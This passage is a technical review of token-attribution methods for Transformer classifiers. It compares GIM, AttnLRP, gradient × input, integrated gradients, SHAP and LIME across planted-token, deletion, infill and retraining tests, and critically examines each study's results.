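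The researchers tested GIM on seven language models that answered yes-or-no questions about each text. The table gives comprehensiveness, here the average relative drop in output as they replaced more and more of the top-scoring tokens with a space. Higher values are better.

| Model | Film reviews: gradient × input | AttnLRP | GIM | Hate speech: gradient × input | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
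| Gemma-2 2B | 0.15 | – | 0.60 | 0.07 | – | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.04 | – | 0.44 | 0.08 | – | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

AttnLRP is a newer form of relevance propagation, with no version for Gemma. AttnLRP and GIM both beat gradient × input on every model they cover here, and their scores are similar. On tweet sentiment, GIM beat gradient × input on six of the seven models and scored slightly lower on the seventh (0.72 against 0.73). Integrated gradients was erratic. On film reviews, it equalled GIM with the smaller Gemma model (0.60) but scored 0.00 with the smaller Qwen model.

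There are reasons to be cautious about some of these results. Edin and colleagues chose the factor of 2 in the softmax partly based on its results on the hate-speech data with Gemma-2 2B. The smallest Llama model classified every film review as positive, so its attribution scores explain a prediction that never changes. The paper lists Ali and colleagues' method among those it compares, but the main results omit it, so they don't show how much GIM improves on simply holding attention constant.

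The researchers also removed each change in turn, on five of the models. These are the average comprehensiveness scores:

| Version | Film reviews | Tweets | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Without constant normalisers | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Without halving | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient × input | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

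The correction for self-repair, the paper's main discovery, makes the smallest difference, perhaps because words keep the part of their scores that comes from their values. The correction helped more on film reviews and hate speech in the opposite test, which removes the lowest-scoring tokens first. Halving makes the largest difference, and its effect compounds from layer to layer, since a path through ten products shrinks by a factor of 1,024 relative to one that bypasses them.

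The changes also depend on each other. With Qwen-2.5 3B, full GIM scored 0.63 on hate speech, but leaving out the constant normalisers raised this to 0.81. Adding constant normalisers alone to gradient × input lowered the same model's score from 0.53 to 0.18. Ali and colleagues' finding that constant normalisers bring most of the benefit therefore doesn't carry over to every Transformer. Edin and colleagues developed the softmax change by trial and error and write that there is still no deeper theoretical explanation of why the changes help.

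### Relevance propagation after 2022

AttnLRP (2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that it splits relevance equally between any two quantities the network multiplies and uses a first-order Taylor approximation at the softmax. In practice, AttnLRP is gradient × input with altered derivatives, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a closely related version this way.

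When a network multiplies three numbers, halving gives scores that depend on how the multiplications are grouped, even though the function is the same. You et al. use the example 2·3·4 = 24. If the network computes (2·3)·4, the 4 gets 12 and the product 2·3 gets 12, which is then split into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If it computes 2·(3·4), the 2 gets 12 and the other numbers get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives 24 for every number in both cases, and Shapley values would give 8. GIM halves in the same way, so it has the same problem.

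You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with Ali and colleagues' constant attention, using BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews. AttnLRP did better in tests that insert or delete many words, but constant attention agreed better with leave-one-out. Most of that advantage came from the middle and later layers, and AttnLRP's rules could be the better choice in earlier ones. The researchers suspect that AttnLRP agreed less well with leave-one-out because its softmax approximation describes small changes in the attention scores and can miss the large effect of removing a word.

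Some methods still treat attention weights as constants. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes another 2026 method, DAVE, that passes relevance only through the values. Implementations with the same name can also differ. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of Ali and colleagues' method applied relevance rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward ones.

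*Layer-wise Target Propagation* replaces the equal split with adjustable weights. It holds the normalisers constant and combines the paths through queries, keys and values with weights that sum to 1. The paper tests this on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens and measuring how much of the probability of the correct answer remains. A second test does the reverse, keeping only the top-scoring tokens.

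| Method | Top tokens removed (lower is better) | Only top tokens kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Gradient × input | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 69.3 | 99.5 |

Gradient × input was barely better than random here, although it did well in Ali and colleagues' tests on much smaller models. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP or GIM, so it can't show which corrected method is best.

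The new method's softmax approximation breaks exact conservation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also prefers AttnLRP, which relaxes strict conservation, because its scores are more faithful than those of the alternatives. Relaxing conservation seems reasonable, because a correct total doesn't show that each word's share is right. A method could assign the whole logit to the word "the" and its scores would still add up perfectly. A badly wrong total does indicate a problem, as it did with LayerNorm.

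### Redundant parts of a network

Redundancy also occurs between whole components of a network. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small Transformers to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each network had four layers, with 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks in total. Ye ranked these 20 components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and then by how much switching each one off reduced accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting.

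In the sorting networks, many heads in the second layer had large gradients but mattered little individually. Ye calls these "gradient bloats". Switching off one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while switching them off together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage the individual results predict, but an additive prediction would use the sum of the individual losses, not their average. Ye counts 35 such heads across ten networks, an average of 3.5 per network, so if the joint test removed all of them, the joint loss would be about four times the additive prediction.

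In attention self-repair, redundancy makes gradients too small, but here the redundant heads have large gradients, and Ye concludes that the gradient overvalues them. But the heads are important jointly, so their large gradients may be closer to the truth than the small effects measured one head at a time. Ye's measure also tends to be larger in early layers, whatever a component does. The experiment uses networks of 20 components on synthetic tasks and takes gradients with respect to weights, so it doesn't show how word scores behave in a text classifier. It does show that redundancy can make one-at-a-time tests a misleading check on gradients.

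### One word at a time or several

With the saturated logit min(k, 1) described earlier, each of two positive words scores 0. This is the correct score for the effect of removing either word alone. A reader goes wrong only by treating the scores as additive, summing the two zeros and concluding that the classifier ignores praise.

The double-counted product is a different case, because the error concerns a single word and comes from the linear approximation. When one word supplies both the query and the key, gradient × input gives it a score of 360, although removing it changes the product by only 180. In the attention example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, deleting either of the first two words leaves the output at 1, but gradient × input through the values gives each of them 0.5. Those scores are wrong for a single deletion but divide the joint effect of the two words fairly.

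Edin and colleagues use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have been fatal. Preventing one shot at a time suggests that neither soldier was responsible, and only preventing both reveals their role. Edin and colleagues accept that the choice between individual and joint effects depends on the causal question. GIM is based on the assumption, which they call naive, that a change in the input will alter all the interacting attention scores together.

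The same choice affects the tests. Comprehensiveness removes more and more of the top-scoring words, so it favours scores that reflect the words' joint effects, whereas leave-one-out favours scores that reflect each word's individual effect. That may be why AttnLRP does better on deletion tests while constant attention agrees better with leave-one-out.

Another option is to learn scores by testing many combinations. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for the internal components of language models. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k components with the highest scores, and replaces the activity of the others with that from a different input. It then adjusts the scores so that the original answer survives. The first training step amounts to gradient × input with the average subtracted, and later steps account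 for how components work together. In September 2026, the method led a public benchmark for locating such components with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It needs many training steps, whereas GIM needs one backward pass. Its scores rank components by priority, so they don't add up to the output either.

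## Gradient scores checked against planted words, deletion and retraining

An attribution method's rank depends partly on how researchers test it, and tests can disagree widely. In one set of experiments, the gradient norm finds almost every word that BERT is known to rely on, while in others, gradient scores do little better than random numbers. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the scores have a sign, and some from the damage the tests do to a text.

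### Words planted in the training data

Nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues got round this by adding artificial tokens to the training data and letting those tokens decide the label. They used single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of ordinary texts, into which they inserted new tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and set the label by one of three rules:

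- Single token: "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if another special token also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" occur, and whichever comes first gives the class.

For the two-token rules, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a single token would not help the model predict the label.

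They trained BERT and an LSTM on the enlarged datasets. On test texts that all followed the planted rule, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the ordinary words did not help predict the labels. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first (or in the first two places, for the two-token rules), averaged over the three datasets.

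| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from zero | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from the mask token | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
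| LSTM, integrated gradients from zero | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect for BERT but the worst of these methods for the LSTM. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM but found fewer than half of the planted tokens in BERT. A method that worked on the simplest rule could fail on a harder one. For the LSTM trained on IMDB, gradient × input always found the single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 on the token-in-context rule.

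The results depended heavily on how a method reduces the gradient to one number. Summing absolute values worked as well as taking the Euclidean length, but averaging the signed components lowered BERT's precision to about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative components cancel. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token rules in BERT, although other researchers had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. All these results come from a single training run.

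### Large scores with the wrong sign

Gradient × input seems to have given the planted tokens large scores in BERT too, but often with the wrong sign. On IMDB it ranked the single planted token first in 59% of reviews, yet the token's average rank was 106. In the other 41%, its average rank must have been (106 − 0.59)/0.41, or about 257. Random scores ranked the token 120th on average in the LSTM's tests, which implies reviews of about 240 tokens. BERT's texts may be slightly longer because it splits some words into pieces. So when the token wasn't first, it was nearly always last. The same calculation gives an average rank in these cases of 24 on SST-2, where texts have about 21 tokens, and 55 on the comments, which have about 53.

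The likely cause is a LayerNorm at BERT's input, which normalises the sum of each word's embedding and a vector for its position. For a LayerNorm, k in Euler's theorem is close to 0, so gradient × input taken just before this one is almost exactly zero for every word. The computed score would then be mostly rounding error, which is larger for words with large gradients and can have either sign.

This explanation is untested, but it would account for the identical results for gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero. If f(αx) = f(x) for every positive α, differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

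∇f(αx) = ∇f(x)/α

Every gradient on the path to the zero vector is then a multiple of the gradient at the text, so averaging them multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The two methods had the same precision to two decimal places in all nine combinations of dataset and rule, whether Bastings and colleagues used 100 or 1,000 steps and whether they used logits or probabilities. Taking the gradient after the first LayerNorm would avoid this particular problem.

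### The rule that depends on word order

On the ordered pairs, BERT gave opposite labels to texts that contained the same planted tokens in a different order, so it was clearly using token order. The gradient norm highlights "#0" and "#1" in either order, so a developer could see from the heatmap which tokens to investigate, but not that their order decides the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that word scores don't show a model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

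An order-dependent rule doesn't require interactions. An additive classifier can follow one if its position weights fall from the start of the text to the end. Suppose "#1" adds the weight of its position to the logit and "#0" subtracts the weight of its own, so whichever comes first determines the class. If "#1" has a weight of 2 and a later "#0" has a weight of 1, the logit is 2 − 1 = 1 and the correct scores are 2 and −1. A ranking by signed score puts "#0" at the bottom because it counts against the predicted class. The test would count this as a miss, although both scores are correct. A network trained on Bastings and colleagues' data needs a more complicated rule, because lone tokens have no meaning there, but the ordered-pair test may still underrate signed methods.

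Another weakness of the two-token rules is that every text in the artificial test set contains both tokens, so a classifier that used only the first "#0" or "#1" would also be 100% accurate. The lone tokens in the training data discourage this shortcut, but the accuracy figures can't rule it out. A method that finds only one of the two tokens might be describing the network correctly. For the LSTM, this seems unlikely to fully explain the gradient norm's scores of about 0.5, because integrated gradients and LIME found more than three-quarters of the tokens.

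### Deleting or masking ordinary words

Planted tokens are unusually strong clues, so most research instead uses ordinary texts and checks whether removing the top-scoring words changes the prediction. In a 2020 comparison, Atanasova and colleagues masked words in steps of 10% up to 100%, starting with the highest scores, and measured the model's performance at each step. The table gives the area under the performance curve for BERT. Lower is better because masking important words should reduce performance.

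| Method | Inference (e-SNLI) | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient × input | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Length of the gradient–input product | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Leave-one-out (by zeroing) | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

The name "InputXGradient" in that paper can mislead because it covers two different scores. Both start by multiplying the gradient and the embedding component by component. The signed score averages the products, which gives the dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks words exactly as gradient × input does. The unsigned score takes the Euclidean norm of the products. The unsigned score was among the best methods, while the signed score was among the worst.

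The paper tests BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, on three tasks each. In all nine combinations, every unsigned gradient score beat every signed method, including LIME and Shapley values. The paper concludes that gradient methods are the most faithful, but these results could equally mean that unsigned scores are more faithful than signed ones.

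On film reviews, leave-one-out's ranking did much worse than a random one, which is hard to believe of a method that measures the effect of removing a word. A sign error could produce this result, and so could saturation. If zeroing any single word hardly changes the output, many scores are nearly tied, and their order may follow the order of the text. Masking words in that order would then remove one continuous stretch and leave the rest readable, while random masking damages every sentence. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

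Leemann and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Besides deleting the top-scoring tokens, they ran an insertion test that starts with no text and adds the top-scoring tokens first. Both tests measure the average gap between the model's original output for the class and its output for the altered text. These are averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2:

| Method | IMDB, insertion (lower is better) | IMDB, deletion (higher is better) | Yelp, insertion | Yelp, deletion |
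|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.537 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.271 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 |
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 |

SHAP and LIME had an advantage in this test because the researchers fitted them to 5,000 altered copies of each text and then tested them on similar alterations. Relevance propagation didn't have this advantage, because it needs only one backward pass, but it did almost as well as SHAP. So the amount of computation a method uses can't explain the poor results for gradients. The IMDB models had only two layers each, and GPT-2 reached only 74% accuracy.

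### Signed and unsigned scores on the same texts

Leemann and colleagues don't specify whether the gradient scores in the test had a sign. In a separate comparison, they correlated each method's scores with the word weights of a Naïve Bayes model, which are positive for words typical of good reviews and negative for words typical of bad ones. The rank correlation for gradients was −0.22 with DistilBERT, −0.12 with BERT and 0.03 with GPT-2. SHAP and relevance propagation had correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. The gradient scores thus contained almost no information about which class a word supports. Unsigned scores, such as norms, would produce this result, but so would signed scores with unreliable signs.

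Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested both versions on the same models. They replaced tokens with a marker for unknown words, starting with the highest score, and recorded the percentage they had to replace before the label changed. Lower is better. These are the results for BERT, including a dataset of biographies in which the model predicts the person's profession:

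| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 50 | 46 | 28 |
| Gradient × input | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Integrated gradients (unsigned) | 38 | 39 | 24 |
| SHAP | 22 | 10 | 15 |
| Random | 61 | 58 | 51 |

Gradient × input was no better than random, and the gradient norm was better than random but far behind SHAP. The poor performance Leemann and colleagues found on IMDB is therefore unsurprising, whichever version they used. The sign can explain why the norm beats gradient × input on BERT, but the lack of a sign also hurts the norm on ordinary reviews.

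For example, suppose an additive classifier gives "superb" 5, "fun" 3, "warm" 2 and "dull" −4, and labels a review positive if the sum (the logit) is above 0. A review containing all four words has a logit of 6. Removing words by signed score deletes "superb" and then "fun", so the logit falls to 1 and then to −2, and the label changes at the second word. Removing them by absolute size deletes "superb" and then "dull", so the logit falls to 1 and then rises to 5, and the label stays positive until no words are left. Even an exact measure of each word's strength would therefore do badly on this test if it left out the sign.

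Planted tokens rarely cause this problem. In the single-token test, one token decides the label, nothing of similar strength opposes it, and the method only needs to find the word with the largest effect. Ordinary reviews contain many weaker words on both sides, and several may provide the same evidence. The gradient norm can therefore detect planted tokens in BERT very well even if it is a poor guide to which words to delete. This doesn't explain why sampled Shapley values did so badly in Atanasova and colleagues' study. The studies used different models, datasets and ways of estimating the values, and one or more of these differences may be responsible.

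### Deletion creates unnatural texts

Deleting most of a review often leaves a list of disconnected words. The model never saw such lists in training, so its output may change because the text is strange, regardless of which words are missing. Feng and colleagues' reduced questions show that a model can also stay confident on such fragments without good reason.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much this matters for seven language models with up to eight billion parameters. They kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens in each text and measured how much of the prediction survived:

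retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

They removed the other 80% of tokens in two ways, by deletion and by retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset after excluding words that indicate the label. Infill keeps the text at its original length, but the replacements can still carry some information about the label. For each explanation, they also kept 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

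For example, the model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive-class score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for no text, a gain of 0.28. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. When infill replaces the other words instead, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61 and retention falls to 0.39. The explanation does better than 92% of the random sets under deletion, but only 68% under infill.

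Across the seven models and four datasets, the choice between deletion and infill could change which method looked better. On the inference dataset e-SNLI, with a Llama-3.2 model, attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion, compared with 83.7% for gradient scores. Under infill, attention fell to 42.6%, while gradients stayed at 83.4%. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on IMDB reviews. When the two ways of removing tokens disagree, Basu and Chakraborty advise reporting both and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. That seems sensible, but the two could share an error even when they agree, because each leaves the model with an unnatural text.

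Gradient scores did poorly overall. Under deletion, half of their 28 win rates on English texts were below 50%, compared with 4 of 28 for attention weights. On short film-review sentences, gradient scores fell below 50% for five of the seven models, and in some examples they put most of the importance on words like "a" at the start of a sentence and ignored "gorgeous". Basu and Chakraborty call every win rate below 50% "anti-faithful", which overstates some of the failures, such as a win rate of 49.6%. Win rates ranged from 29.5% for GPT-2 to 97.2% for a Llama-3.1 model, both on e-SNLI. The results include only one kind of gradient score per model, so they don't show whether a different way of reducing the gradient to a score would have helped.

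These findings agree with Edin and colleagues' tests on language models, where gradient × input did much worse than corrected gradients in most cases. Basu and Chakraborty use random baselines, which many deletion benchmarks lack. In a further experiment, they removed steps from the written reasoning of large models and compared their results with those of ERASER, an established benchmark that uses raw scores. The two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER gave a favourable result. Removing almost any step lowered the score sharply, so a large drop did not show that the explanation had picked the right steps.

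Agreement with human readers can't replace such tests. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates on e-SNLI with the words people had marked as relevant, using three of the models. The correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. A heatmap that highlights sensible words may therefore be weak evidence of what the model used.

### Two trainings of the same classifier

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether scores stay the same when they retrain the classifier. They added classification layers with random starting values to four pretrained Transformers and trained the models on four datasets, then repeated the training with different starting values for the added layers. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts.

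Their scores were less similar. For one film-review sentence that both versions of BERT classified as positive, the top quarter of tokens by gradient norm included "substance", "coloring" and "movie" in the first version, and "heart" and "suspense" in the second. Only "at" and "yarn" were in both. The next table shows the average overlap between the top quarters, as a percentage of the tokens in either one. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

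| Method | Two trained versions | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Zafar and colleagues treat the two trained versions as almost functionally equivalent, and conclude from their differing scores that the attribution methods fail. But classifiers can agree on labels and still use different words. Suppose one classifier adds 3 to the logit for "superb" and ignores "moving", while another does the reverse. Both label a review containing the two words as positive, but a faithful method should score the words differently for each classifier. The theoretical requirement that equivalent networks receive equal scores applies only if their outputs are equal for every input, which is a far stricter condition than sharing most labels on a test set.

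The results for SHAP suggest that some of the difference between the two versions is real. SHAP estimates its scores from the classifier's outputs on altered texts, and its overlap of 65% was close to that of the gradient norm. Random sampling in SHAP may explain some of the remaining difference. Integrated gradients had a lower overlap, perhaps because it is more sensitive to small differences between networks or because it adds more noise. Zafar and colleagues mention redundancy as a possible cause, since several words in a review may support the same class. A direct check would be to delete the words that only one version ranks highly and see whether that version's output changes more than the other's.

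### The "untrained" classifier

The gradient norm looks worse in the second column of the table, where its top words overlapped as much between a trained and an "untrained" classifier as between two trained ones. This could mean that the heatmap reflects little of what the network learned. But Zafar and colleagues made the "untrained" classifier by giving new random values only to the classification layers, and kept the Transformer below them, which had already learned a great deal about language.

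The chain rule shows why this matters. For word i, the gradient is

gᵢ = Jᵢᵀu

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the Transformer's output with respect to the word's embedding, and u is the gradient of the logit with respect to that output. Randomising the classification layers changes u but leaves Jᵢ alone. A word that strongly affects the Transformer's output in many directions will have a large gradient norm for most values of u. A signed score also depends on whether the word moves the output towards or away from the predicted class, and that changes with u. This may be why SHAP's overlap fell to 29% while the norm's hardly moved.

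Zafar and colleagues report as a second failure that, even on the untrained classifier, removing the top-scoring words usually changed the label sooner than removing random ones. For BERT on SST-2, the label changed after removing 26% of the tokens when they were ranked by SHAP and 49% when they were ranked randomly. This is weak evidence against the methods, because an untrained classifier still computes its answer from the words, and a faithful method should find the words that determine that answer. But the result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

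Atanasova and colleagues randomised whole networks instead. For BERT, this reduced the agreement between the gradient norm and the words people marked in e-SNLI from 0.615 to 0.255, below the 0.297 for random scores. So the norm depends heavily on what the full network has learned. For an LSTM, agreement fell only from 0.502 to 0.410, perhaps because the network started from pretrained word embeddings.

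The same study has a better way to check whether scores differ because the method is unstable or because the models differ. It compares pairs of networks that have the same design but different starting values, and measures how far their internal activity differs on each text. A consistent method's scores should differ more when the activity differs more. This measure doesn't penalise a method merely for giving different scores to two networks that reach the same label in different ways. However, it averages activity over all layers and units, so it can miss differences that matter to the prediction and include others that don't. Gradient methods and LIME often did well, though no method was best everywhere, and leave-one-out was best for the LSTM.
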